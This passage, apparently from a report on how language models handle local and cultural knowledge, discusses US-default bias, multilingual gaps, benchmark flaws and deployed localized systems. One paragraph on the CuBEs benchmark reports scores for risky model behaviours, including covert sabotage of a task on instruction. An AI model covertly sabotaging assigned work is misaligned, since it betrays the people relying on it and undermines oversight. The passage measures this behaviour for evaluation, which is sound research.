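| Days of the weekend | Saturday, Sunday | the same | the same | 1 | "Saturday and Sunday" | Yes |

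The observed share is 3/4 = 0.75, and the expected share is (0.5 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.375. The US bias is therefore 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375.

The average bias across the 32 models and the 11 languages other than English was 0.24. Half of the responses contained the American answer, compared with the 26% expected from overlap alone. Bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

Correct responses can raise the average, so it is not an error rate. In the invented case, the response about the drinking age raises the score even though it is correct and would help someone in either country. Mor-Lan and colleagues call this intrusion, and it was the most common type, at 17.5% of responses. In their own example, a model answers a Korean question about the user's telephone code by noting that the answer depends on location, then listing the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada,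 and Japan. This is close to what cultural competence requires of a system that doesn't know where the user is, although the choice of the United States as an example is still notable.

Selection, where the model gives an answer that is right for the United States and only some of the countries that speak the language, accounted for 8.7% of responses. An example is answering "911" in Spanish. Erasure, at 6.5%, is the clearest failure because the American answer replaces the local one. For example, when asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date of the American constitution. Another 1.4% of responses used the United States only as a point of comparison.

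The bias also varied by topic. It was 0.30 for questions about the state and country, but only 0.05 for questions about law. The low figure for law may be weak evidence of how well models handle it, because two of the three legal questions can be answered yes or no. American and local answers therefore often coincide by chance, and the expected share was already 54%.

Other tests confirm that the default is not uniformly American. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) found that, when prompts named no country, 33.1% of responses fitted the United States best and 26.9% fitted the United Kingdom. Miao and colleagues asked models to guess a user's country without giving them any clues. Most answers were "unknown", and the country named most often was the United States. Yet when the same models gave a temperature or distance without clues, they mostly used metric units, which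 Americans don't use in daily life.

### Population, and the effect of instruction tuning

LocQA also measures which countries a model favors among those that share a language. A country's regional score is its share of the model's matching answers divided by its share of the data. If Spain accounts for 8% of the matches and 5% of the data, its score is 1.6. A score below 1 means the country appears too rarely. In Spanish, the models favored the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador.

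Scores were about 0.19 higher for every tenfold increase in a country's number of speakers. This relationship accounts for 41% of the variation in scores. Population may not be the direct cause, because larger countries also tend to publish more text. If a system has to guess the country, favoring the larger one is reasonable because more of its users probably live there, but people in smaller countries such as Honduras then get the wrong answer more often.

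Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Tuning increased US bias in every model family they compared, but it generally made the models treat countries that share a language more evenly. Both changes may have occurred because tuned models listed more answers per question. A response that mentions five countries is less dominated by Spain or Mexico, but one of the five is usually the United States. The increase in listing correlated strongly with the increase in US bias (0.95). Its correlation with more even treatment was weaker (0.47) and could be due to chance.

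Mor-Lan and colleagues call the increase in US bias a "cultural alignment tax". For a general assistant, the harm is smaller than the name suggests, because much of it consists of longer lists. A localized application has a stronger reason to avoid such lists, because a customer in Madrid who asks for the emergency number needs 112 and would lose time reading alternatives.

They also repeated the test with the locale in the prompt, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors, though not necessarily more often overall. For example, a model with 30 errors in 100 answers, 10% of them American, gives three American answers, while one with 10 errors, 20% of them American, gives two. Models can still default to the American answer when the prompt names the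 place, so a developer who relies on one line in the prompt should check the answers.

### Local questions in English and in the local language

The explicit–implicit gap doesn't show whether a model reaches local knowledge more easily through English or through the local language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Masked Advantage*, with 79 models and 13 locales, each with its own language. A model may score lower in Bengali simply because its Bengali is weaker, so raw scores can't answer the question. They therefore used two sets of multiple-choice questions for each locale, one on general subjects and one on local culture, and asked each set in both English and the local language.

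The two sets differ in difficulty, so they estimated each model's ability with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where b is the difficulty of the question and θ is the model's ability on that set in that language. They then calculated three differences:

- GlobalGap = θ(general questions, local language) − θ(general questions, English)
- LocalGap = θ(local questions, local language) − θ(local questions, English)
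- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap estimates how much weaker the model is in the local language overall. Subtracting it from LocalGap leaves any advantage the local language has for local knowledge in particular.

For Bengali and Greek, the average GlobalGap was −0.95 and the average LocalGap was −0.26. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English, its chance in the local language is about 47% for a general question and 64% for a local one. The KnowledgeGap is about 0.7. It was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as an advantage that weak command of the language usually hides.

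The direction of translation may account for some of this advantage. The general questions come from a test first written in English, while the local questions come from sources in the local language, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it lowers local-language scores on the general set and English scores on the local set, and both effects increase the KnowledgeGap. Native speakers removed poor translations, which reduces the problem, and translation probably doesn't explain a difference this large.

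LocalGap is the relevant figure for users, because a Telugu speaker gets the model's actual answer, without any adjustment for its weak Telugu. On average, LocalGap was clearly positive for Chinese and French, and near zero or negative for most other languages. The four commercial models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) answered most sets of local questions better in the local language, so a developer using one of them would usually gain nothing by translating customers' questions into English first.

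Every local question in the study began with "In" and the name of the country. The results therefore show that models have much local knowledge and can use it when the question names the country, but they do not show that models would give the local answer otherwise.

### Transfer between languages against localization

Developers want a model to be able to use facts in Korean that it learned in English. One way to achieve this is cross-lingual alignment, which makes the model process sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever their language. This helps with a question like "What percentage of the body is water?" but may do harm with "What is the emergency number?", where a Korean speaker and an American need different answers.

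In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) tested four alignment methods on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in six languages. They measured transfer as the change in accuracy on general questions, and localization as the change in accuracy on questions about everyday culture with the country's name removed. All four methods improved transfer on average, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, and all four reduced localization. Training the model to prefer answers in the language of the question raised accuracy by 1.9 points on the general questions and lowered it by 3.4 on the cultural ones. Training on translated instructions raised accuracy on the general questions by 0.9 points and reduced localization the least.

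Han and colleagues used the steering method of Veselovsky and colleagues to test whether the cultural knowledge was gone or only harder to retrieve. In the model trained on translated instructions, steering toward the local context raised accuracy on the cultural questions from 46.9 to 48.1%. Steering improved transfer most at layer 20 of 48, and localization most at layer 28. Steering at both layers improved both scores, but the trained models' rate of American and British answers never fell all the way to the original model's.

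They conclude that training suppresses most of this knowledge but destroys some of it. The evidence for suppression is good, since a vector can't add facts that the model lacks. The evidence for permanent loss is weaker, because it shows only that one method didn't recover all the answers. Asking the trained models the same questions with the country named would be a more direct test.

The trade-off may also depend on the training method. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer more consistently across languages. The most reliable method, which trains a model to rank the possible answers in the same order in every language, raised consistency for every model and dataset. Some answers ought to differ between languages, such as whether to tip in a restaurant,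 where an English speaker would usually expect yes and a Japanese speaker no. On culture-dependent questions with fixed options, Qi and colleagues found no systematic loss, but in open-ended answers, accuracy fell slightly in languages other than English.

The fixed-option test had only 125 items, so it could have missed a loss of a few points. But a strong push toward consistency did not cause the general damage one would expect if the trade-off were unavoidable. Qi and colleagues also found that the models processed universal and culture-dependent questions in clearly different ways, so training on universal questions may leave much of their behavior on cultural questions intact.

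The findings of Zhang and colleagues and of Han and colleagues are compatible, because questions that name the country test whether a model has local knowledge, while those that leave it out test whether the model uses that knowledge without being told to. A model can give the Korean emergency number when the question mentions Korea but be less likely to give it when the question is merely in Korean. Mor-Lan and colleagues' results on instruction tuning support this distinction less directly, since tuned models often added the American answer to a correct local one. The loss that Han and colleagues measured may matter little for a localized application, which can state the country, but it matters more for a general assistant, which often has only the language as a clue.

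Developers could also teach a model during training which facts belong to which place. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained small models from scratch on news articles, some of them with labels giving each article's web address, country and continent, and others without. They then asked questions such as which agency publishes the census, and checked whether the model's preference moved toward the right answer when they changed the country in the prompt. Among models with 3 billion weights, it did so in 24.1% of cases with labeled training and 21.4% without. With 1 billion weights, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. Labels helped a little and size helped much more, but stating the country in the prompt was usually not enough to make these small models switch to the right answer.

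### Facts that models do not have, and newer models

Language models lack some local facts altogether. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate in a given year. It asked about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa. In English, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 answered 28 or 29% of the Nigerian questions correctly, compared with 66 to 79% of the British and American ones. No model exceeded 31% on Nigeria in any language.

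Letting the models reply in English to questions in a Nigerian language changed average accuracy by less than two points, so their errors did not come from difficulty writing in that language. Two smaller models adapted to Nigerian languages did worse than the three leading ones, which suggests that more training in a language does not teach a model official figures. The questions are less independent than their number suggests, since 81 of the Nigerian answers come from one survey report. But the pattern held when Afolabi and colleagues extended the test to all 54 African countries. The best model they tested correctly answered 96% of the questions on culture and 98% of those on politics, but only 26% of those on statistics.

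How much the layer must contain therefore depends on the kind of fact. A guide to Nigerian festivals might need little more than the country's name in the prompt, whereas an assistant for Nigerian health officials needs the survey reports. The diabetes clinic's revised diet sheet is an extreme example of information that the layer must supply.

Recent models have mostly faced only one half of the problem, because the tests that include them tend to name the country.

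| Study | Models tested | How the question indicates the place |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Aya-8b | By language alone, and by naming the country |
| Han and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | By language alone |
| Mor-Lan and colleagues | 32, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 | Mainly by language alone |
| Miao and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and Llama 3.2 | By no hints, indirect hints or naming the country |
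| Zhang and colleagues | 79, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | By naming the country |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 | By naming the country |

The average bias of 0.24 describes models up to the generation of GPT-5.1 and may not hold for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Larger models had smaller explicit–implicit gaps, which gives some reason to expect improvement, but they also had more US bias in LocQA. The somewhat newer models that Miao and colleagues tested still often used the wrong units for the user's country. Testing the latest models on the 44 LocQA questions would cost little and would show whether the bias has changed.

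### Values and manners

Most of these tests use facts because researchers can check the answers. Mor-Lan and colleagues state that LocQA does not cover values or moral norms. Its questions include whether carrying pepper spray is illegal and which telephone greeting is most common. It has no questions about whether a father should tell his daughter to carry pepper spray, or how to tell a grieving client that a claim has failed. The insurer's assistant could give 112 as the emergency number every time and still address an elderly customer too familiarly.

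Miao and colleagues went a little beyond facts by testing words whose use varies between cultures and individuals, such as "afternoon" or "few". They set no correct answers, but found that the models' choices shifted as a conversation revealed more about the user's background. Without any hints, the choices sometimes leaned toward the country where the model was developed. Bounhar and colleagues included everyday behavior in their questions, but Gemini wrote the answers, which the researchers then filtered, so a high score partly reflects agreement with Gemini about how Moroccans or Egyptians behave.

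There is also less reason to expect naming the country to work for values. A model can give the right emergency number if it knows only that the user is in Spain, because the number is the same for everyone there. But people in Spain disagree about how strictly to raise children or how much to defer to a doctor, so a model that knows only the country can at best give the most common view. The rise in stereotyped writing after a prompt named the country may be an example of this. On such questions, the insurer or the clinic would learn more from asking its own customers or patients than from adding the country to the prompt.

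## What tests of each goal measure

The diabetes clinic could choose a model for its chatbot by comparing scores on a general benchmark or by testing each model on the clinic's own 300 questions about meals and medicines. A general benchmark uses the same questions for every system and covers many groups, so people can compare both, but its scores may not predict how a chatbot behaves with patients. The clinic's own test should predict that better because its questions resemble the ones patients ask, but the results would be of little use to a bank or a school.

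### How an average can mislead

Suppose a general benchmark has the same number of questions for each of 20 groups. System A answers 92% correctly for 19 of the groups and 40% for the twentieth, so its average is

(19 × 92 + 40) / 20 = 89.4%.

System B answers 89% correctly for every group. A buyer who goes by the average will choose A, although B would answer the twentieth group correctly more than twice as often. Weighting the groups by population can leave the failure with almost no effect on the average. If the twentieth group makes up 0.5% of users, A's average rises to 91.7%.

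Publishing a score for each group solves this problem with little extra work. Even 50 questions per group are enough to distinguish a score of 40% from one of 92%. But separate scores help only the groups that the benchmark lists. If it counts Sylheti speakers under "Bangladesh", it reports their results only as part of a larger average.

A local test of the twentieth group would reveal its 40% score but wouldn't measure the other 19 groups. Suppose the developer retrains system A, which raises the twentieth group to 90% and lowers the others to 85%. The local test shows a gain of 50 points, while the average over all groups falls from 89.4% to 85.25%. A clinic that serves only the twentieth group can ignore this loss, but the company that supplies the model has to consider it because its users come from all 20 groups.

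### What a general score contains

A score can be hard to interpret even for a single group. NormAd is a general benchmark of 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The model is asked whether a character's behavior is acceptable and answers "yes", "no" or "neither". The prompt gives a specific rule, a country with an abstract value, or only a country. "Neither" is correct when the rule paired with the story doesn't apply to it.

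Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, point out that one answer therefore stands for two decisions: whether the rule applies, and whether the behavior follows it. They put the two questions separately to seven models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8, and scored each decision with

J = share of positive cases identified + share of negative cases identified − 1.

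A perfect model scores 1. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, because it identifies all of one kind and none of the other.

| | Rule given | Only the country given |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original question | 78% | 55% |
| J for whether the rule applies | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| J for whether the behavior follows it | 0.88 | 0.53 |

Much of the fall comes from a fault in the question, so the first row alone doesn't show that the models know little about the countries. When the prompt gives only a country, it leaves out the rule that the model is supposed to find irrelevant. In the "neither" stories, the country it names isn't even the one the story was written for. This fault affects the decision about when a norm applies, which is a large part of cultural competence.

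The choice of questions can distort a score too. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) audited SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions. Of the 128 questions about Colombia, 117 ask when a municipality was founded, and the audit traced all 117 to one contributor. Questions about the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) make up 8.4% of the test, but only 5.4% without Colombia. A model that memorized the founding dates could gain up to 32 points on the Global South questions without learning anything else about the region.

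Zahra and colleagues also examined 600 conversations from the platform behind Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. English prompts made up 76% of the sample, while English speakers are an estimated 26% of internet users. This gap is a sign that the platform's users are a narrow group, though many people write to chatbots in English as a second language. The audit's scores for cultural responsiveness are weaker evidence than these counts, because on two of the six dimensions the two raters agreed less often than expected by chance.

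*GYROval* (2026) counts fourteen instruments for measuring the values or cultural orientation of language models, and notes that scores from different frameworks can't be placed on one scale. A general benchmark therefore allows comparison only between systems tested on it.

### Answers that change with the wording

Researchers often test whether a model responds to culture by adding a detail about the user and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) tested four models with both cultural details and details that should not matter. All except GPT-4 changed their answers considerably with both kinds of detail, even on tests meant to be culturally neutral. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) found that irrelevant details could shift answers as much as demographic ones, though less systematically.

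Those models are now obsolete, but the experiments still show why a test needs a control. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026) added medically irrelevant cultural details to 150 questions from doctors' licensing exams, producing 1,350 variants. As a control, it added neutral text to other copies to check whether length alone affected accuracy. The cultural details lowered accuracy. The clinic could run the same kind of test by adding a patient's birthplace to some questions and the color of the patient's front door to others.

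Such a test would need more than one cultural detail, however. According to *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), different cues for the same group lead to different results. A test that signals a patient's background only through a Bengali name may not predict how a model responds when a patient mentions a festival.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the format. In some runs they reversed the order of the options, and in others they asked for an option's number instead of its text. They compared the results with answers from people in 15 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the format changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A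 researcher who used only one format could easily have mistaken its effect for a cultural leaning.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. When the scale had no neutral option, the model ranked some countries above others. When they added one, it chose "no preference" every time. They conclude that the ranking came largely from the forced choice. That seems right for a model that can decline to choose, but some applications, such as ranking two applicants, force a choice. The better test format is the one that matches the application, and a general benchmark can't match every application.

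They also tested whether results on a few cultural dimensions predict the rest. They grouped 65 countries by six dimensions, such as individualism, and then by fewer. Groupings based on one or two dimensions matched the six-dimension grouping only slightly better than chance. This was true of both people's and models' survey answers, so a narrow survey would be a poor basis for a broad claim even if every model were perfectly stable.

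### From survey values to behavior

Many general tests compare a model's answers with surveys of national values. Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, asked whether models' writing reflects such values. They had six models explain 345 topics and write children's stories on 35 others, for people of 193 nationalities. The texts varied with the nationality. For example, GPT-3.5 used the name Raj in stories for Indian children and Oliver in stories for British children.

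For each country, Bhatt and Diaz then ranked the others twice, once by how similar the texts were and once by how similar the survey values were. If values shaped the texts, the two rankings should have agreed. The correlations were close to zero, slightly positive with one survey and slightly negative with another. They conclude that even a model that matched every country's survey values might not be culturally competent in use.

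The experiment supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. It compared the models' texts with people's survey answers and never gave the models the survey, so the results don't show whether a model's own answers predict its writing. It also measured similarity by shared words, and an explanation of inertia should use much the same words for every nationality. Still, inferring a story's quality from a survey score requires evidence that the two are linked, and this large study found almost none.

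*CuBEs*, a newer test of behavior, scored 13 models from 1 to 10 on six risky behaviors, both in scenarios set in one of 12 countries and in scenarios with no stated culture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.8 for political bias without a stated culture but averaged 2.7 across the countries. Kimi K2's score for covertly sabotaging a task on instruction rose from 4.7 to 8.3. A developer who relied on the scenarios with no stated culture would have overestimated the first risk in those countries and underestimated the second. The two bias scores don't measure quite the same thing, because bias scenarios set outside the West often concerned religion or colonial history instead of American party politics. However, those local topics are the ones that users there would encounter.

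### Health questions with implied norms

CCBench, by Varadarajan and colleagues, tests models in conditions closer to actual use. Models read simulated patients' earlier conversations and then advised them. The benchmark scores how models handle both the norms that patients followed and the norms that they rejected. GPT-5.2 accommodated only 6.5% of the norms that patients followed.

Whether a simulated patient follows a norm depends on the patient's values. For example, reluctance to ask a doctor questions is linked to respect for authority and to politeness. A patient who holds both values follows the norm, and one who rejects both avoids it. If the patient holds only one, the norm counts as neutral and isn't scored. The researchers assigned the values at random, so a patient's culture alone doesn't reveal which norms the patient follows.

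With the earlier conversations, GPT-5.2's answers suited patients on 51.7% of the norms they rejected, compared with 47.3% when the model had no information about the patient. Most of this apparent success required no adaptation, since a standard answer that never mentions the family also suits someone who doesn't want the family involved.

The simple average of 6.5% and 51.7% is 29.1%, which would conceal how rarely the model accommodated the norms that patients followed. Varadarajan and colleagues therefore use the harmonic mean, which is high only if both rates are high:

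2 × 6.5 × 51.7 / (6.5 + 51.7) ≈ 11.5%.

A clinic still can't use the result to estimate how often its chatbot will fail. GPT-5.2 helped select the 52 questions for their relevance to nearly all the norms, so they aren't a random sample of what patients ask. It also took part in the background conversations, wrote the checklists and graded the answers, which may have favored its own answers. No real patient read the advice. CCBench is more realistic in format than a survey, but it is a general benchmark, better suited to comparing models than to approving one for a particular clinic.

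### Agent tasks in five languages

Translating an existing test is a common compromise between general and local testing. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) examines how much translation affects scores. It starts from 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for agents (systems that carry out several steps with tools such as web search). A machine-translated version already existed in Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese.

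Mistranslation made some of its tasks impossible to get right. The answer to one was "CUB", the Olympic code for Cuba, which the translation had turned into the Arabic for a lion cub. Other tasks were translated accurately but kept a foreign setting. A Korean task about returning empty bottles on a road trip still used American highways and miles, so the reviewers changed these to Korean roads and kilometers and used the local recycling reward.

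The researchers first ran automatic checks, for example for the wrong language or an answer leaked into the question. Language models then checked each task for specific faults. Finally, a bilingual linguist corrected it, and a second linguist and a machine learning researcher reviewed the result. The scores of all three models they tested rose in every language, by 10.9 to 32.7 points. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 79.4% on the English tasks, had these results:

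| Language | Machine translation | After review | Share of the gap to English removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 32.1% | 49.1% | 36% |
| German | 49.7% | 66.7% | 57% |
| Hindi | 29.7% | 62.4% | 66% |
| Korean | 33.3% | 58.8% | 55% |
| Portuguese | 49.1% | 63.0% | 46% |

About two-thirds of the model's apparent weakness in Hindi came from faults in the test, not all of them cultural. Correctness changed most often on tasks where the question and its answer had not matched, and least often where reviewers had flagged unnatural phrasing. Many tasks had several faults, so nobody can say exactly how much each kind contributed. The smallest remaining gap, GPT-5.4's 3.1 points in German, amounts to five tasks out of 165, too few to establish a difference.

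The bottle task also shows that localization makes results harder to compare across languages. Once the roads, units and reward have changed, a Korean and an American agent no longer face the same problem. The reviewers tried to keep the difficulty equal, partly by searching the web themselves, but a Korean recycling rule may still be easier or harder to find than an American one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that tasks written locally from scratch capture local detail best, but consider them too costly to create for every language. Adapted tasks are a reasonable choice for comparing languages, but a Korean firm that wants an agent for its own office would learn more from its own tasks.

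### Business emails judged by Japanese readers

In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) tested an LLM on a single task, translating emails from an American employee to a Japanese supervisor. Employees of a large technology firm wrote five fictional emails: a request for more time, a refusal of an invitation, a disagreement about a deadline, an apology for an error and a thank-you note. GPT-4.5 translated each email with three different prompts, and 50 native Japanese speakers rated all 15 translations.

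| Prompt | How the translation used names | Appropriateness (out of 7) | Willingness to comply (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Translate" only | First names, with an honorific for the supervisor | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| States who is writing to whom | Surnames, with an honorific for the supervisor | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Also explains Japanese etiquette | Supervisor's surname and job title, sender's full name | 5.83 | 5.64 |

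The prompt that stated the audience achieved about two-thirds of the gain in appropriateness. But it also told the model to act as an experienced translator and to write politely, so stating the audience may not explain all of that improvement. The further gain from explaining the etiquette was too small to distinguish from chance. However, only the prompt that explained the etiquette produced a clear increase in readers' willingness to comply.

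A survey of the model's values could not have shown this because, as Tenzer and colleagues note, a model might give answers that favor hierarchy in a questionnaire and still write a blunt email to a boss. Their test is much closer to actual use, though the readers only imagined being supervisors, and 41 of the 50 were women. The results support predictions about similar emails to similar readers, but not about how GPT-4.5 would handle a Japanese complaint to a bank. The researchers also warn that a short prompt may not be enough for languages with less training data.

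### A protocol in layers

Bagheri Nezhad proposes replacing the single score with a five-layer protocol, with each layer addressing a different question about the test. The last column shows how the layers apply to the clinic.

| Layer | Common shortcut | Recommended practice | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Listing countries or languages | Report who wrote the items, which varieties they cover and who is missing | State that the Bengali questions use the standard written language, not Sylheti |
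| Ways of asking | Multiple choice only | Add open answers, comparisons between answers and an analysis of errors | Let the chatbot write full replies, and read the bad ones |
| Realism | Isolated text questions | Add conversations, images, web tasks and regional situations | Include follow-up questions and photographs of meals |
| Community review | Experts or automatic scoring only | Involve native speakers and analyze their disagreements | Ask patients as well as nurses |
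| Adaptation report | Calling the system "culture-tuned" | Report the source of the training data, the intended users and any losses for others | Record the prompt, the diet sheets and the groups that did worse |

The protocol keeps multiple-choice questions because they make comparison easy, so it allows both general and local testing. A supplier could publish results from a shared set of questions, and each clinic could add its own conversations and reviewers. But the protocol sets no passing marks and gives no rule for combining the layers, so two developers could follow it and still produce results that nobody can compare. No experiment has yet shown that systems tested this way serve people better.

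### What a developer may claim

Bagheri Nezhad's rule that claims should not go beyond the tested settings is easy to accept but leaves room for argument about what counts as a setting. For the tests described here, reasonable limits would be these:

| Result | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| High average on a general benchmark | The system does well on these questions overall | It serves every group well |
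| High score for every listed group | None of these groups has a large problem with these questions | It serves unlisted groups, or behaves well in conversation |
| Success on adapted agent tasks | It can do such tasks in this language with these tools | It is ready for a particular office |
| Approval from intended readers | Such texts suit readers like these | Readers will act on them, or other texts will suit them |
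| Pass on the clinic's own test | This version answers such questions acceptably for the three groups | It suits another clinic, or will still pass after a change of model |

The last claim is narrow but sufficient for localization, whereas cultural competence requires a claim about people the evaluator hasn't tested. Suppose an evaluator drew 20 groups at random from all the groups in the world, and the system served every one of them well. As many as 14% of all groups could still be badly served, because a system with that failure rate would serve all 20 sampled groups well about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Real benchmarks provide weaker evidence, because researchers choose groups for which they can find data or annotators rather than at random.

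A developer who wants to claim cultural competence needs several kinds of evidence: separate scores for many groups, cases where the model should not adapt, and tests over several turns with people whose culture is unfamiliar to the model. Rejecting a model takes less evidence. If it scores poorly on a general test of simple questions in Bengali, a clinic can reject it without writing its own test, provided the questions are sound.

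### Who should write and grade a local test

The clinic's test should start from the questions it has collected from patients. Bengali speakers should write the Bengali questions directly, which avoids the faults that Kim and colleagues had to repair. They should write what they would ask themselves, not what they think Bengalis ask, or the test may collect stereotypes. The clinic should also limit how many questions each person contributes, so that no one's special interest dominates the test, as happened with the Colombian towns. The chatbot's developers should not see all the questions in advance.

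The right grader depends on what is being graded. A nurse or pharmacist has to judge whether advice about tablets is safe, even if patients like it. Patients are better judges of whether a reply is polite or talks down to them. For the Bengali answers, the clinic needs someone who can judge both the medicine and the language, or two people who can do so together.

Graders from one country can't simply replace those from another. For *CuBEs*, 60 people in 12 countries judged whether short dialogues showed a given behavior, such as stereotyping. The majority verdict was the same in all 12 countries on only one of 11 questions, and on four questions some countries reached opposite verdicts. Claude had written the dialogues to suit each country, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in the texts. With five graders per country, one person could also change a country's verdict.

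A language model could grade thousands of answers cheaply, but its judgments may match some groups' judgments better than others'. To test this, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) had models judge texts without specifying whose perspective to take, then compared the results with each demographic group's ratings. The clinic could use a model to look for obvious errors, such as a reply in the wrong language. Before relying on it to judge tone, staff should compare its grades with patients' grades separately for each of the three groups, since good agreement on the English answers could hide poor agreement on the Bengali ones.

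High agreement between graders can also be misleading when most answers are good. If two graders each approve 92% of answers but choose them at random, they will still agree

0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 85% of the time.

Actual agreement of 90% would then be only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The clinic should therefore look at the answers that at least one grader rejected. Two nurses who disagree about a dose have to settle it before the chatbot goes live. But if two patients disagree about whether a reply is too familiar, both may be right, and the clinic could let patients choose how the chatbot addresses them.

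## What it takes to adapt a system to one community

The diabetes clinic is imaginary, so it can't show whether real teams have the people and money to localize a system. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines eight systems already in use across seven countries: India, Bangladesh, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Ghana and Colombia. The systems cover 18 languages and help with farming, health, schooling and court documents. The researchers interviewed ten developers and seven subject experts who had worked on them.

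The study covers only systems with active users, so it shows what localization took in projects that reached users, but not how often such projects fail. It includes no interviews with the farmers, patients or teachers who use the systems.

### Six factors in the design

Dennison and colleagues sort the teams' decisions under six factors: language, institution, safety, task, end-user demography and domain.

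Shiksha Copilot, which writes lesson plans for Indian teachers, uses two models to produce them in Kannada. GPT-4 wrote good lessons in English but struggled in Kannada, while Sarvam 2B, an Indian model, wrote fluent Kannada but weaker lessons, so the developers had GPT-4 write each lesson and Sarvam 2B translate it. Language was a harder problem for VetBot, which advises farmers on their animals, because farmers in Tamil Nadu use several words for "fever". Its developers added these variants to the prompt until there were too many to maintain, then asked farmers to write in standard Tamil.

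Lesson plans had to meet institutional requirements because teachers submit them to supervisors as official records. Teachers would not use a plan in the wrong format, however good the lesson was, and the Indian states of Telangana and Karnataka prescribe different formats. Safety could also depend on local law. ASHABot, an assistant for Indian health workers, rejects questions about the sex of an unborn baby, which Indian law forbids anyone to reveal.

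ReadAI had to be adapted to its task, which is to listen to children reading aloud and record their mistakes. Ordinary speech recognition works out what a speaker probably meant, so it corrects the errors a reading test has to count. The developers made their system rely more on the sound itself. Their first model, trained on recordings made with noise-canceling microphones, also did badly in the noisy places where the tests happen, so they had to collect new recordings.

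End-user demography covers age, income, literacy, gender and region. For a lesson on vitamins, Shiksha Copilot's model suggested Caesar salad, which few children in rural India have seen. The developers now ask for Indian examples in the prompt. They also divide Karnataka into three regions that differ in food, dialect and climate, and leave the final choice of example to the teacher. Domain means the specialist knowledge that an answer requires. VetBot once returned treatments for goats when someone asked about lambs, because the Tamil term for "lamb", *semmari aadu*, contains the word for "goat", *aadu*.

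A cultural-knowledge benchmark might well have caught the Caesar salad, since these benchmarks usually cover food, and it would have revealed some of the weakness in Kannada. It would have missed the lesson format, the background noise and the need to preserve a child's mistakes. It would probably have missed the lambs, unless it included livestock. Such a benchmark hardly tests two factors, institution and task, and a mistake in either was enough to make a system useless.

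A local team can also overlook problems that a general test would cover. The eight teams checked their systems for accuracy and obvious danger, but lacked the time and money to check for subtler harms such as caste bias.

### PROMPTS: text messages for mothers

Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit, runs PROMPTS, which sends text messages to pregnant women and new mothers and answers their questions. It began as a checklist that health workers went through with women after birth. *The role of the community of purpose in maternal mHealth interventions* describes how Jacaranda turned the checklist into text messages because there were too few workers for home visits, then refined the messages in focus groups with mothers. Text messages suit these users because more than half had phones without internet access in 2020, according to *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking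 behavior*. Dennison and colleagues put the number of users at about 350,000, presumably counting only active users, since over 750,000 women had enrolled by late 2021.

A question from a mother now goes through several steps.

1. A small model labels the message by topic and estimates the risk of an emergency. Annotators labeled about 100,000 earlier messages by hand to train it, because mothers mix English with local languages and standard classifiers failed on the mixture. Microsoft Research and Strathmore University helped to develop models for this sorting.
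2. Medical and urgent questions go to a help desk with human staff.
3. A language model answers the rest, and another model checks each reply against the question before it goes out.
4. In a newly added language such as Hausa, staff also review the replies until the developers trust them. Replies in Swahili go out directly.

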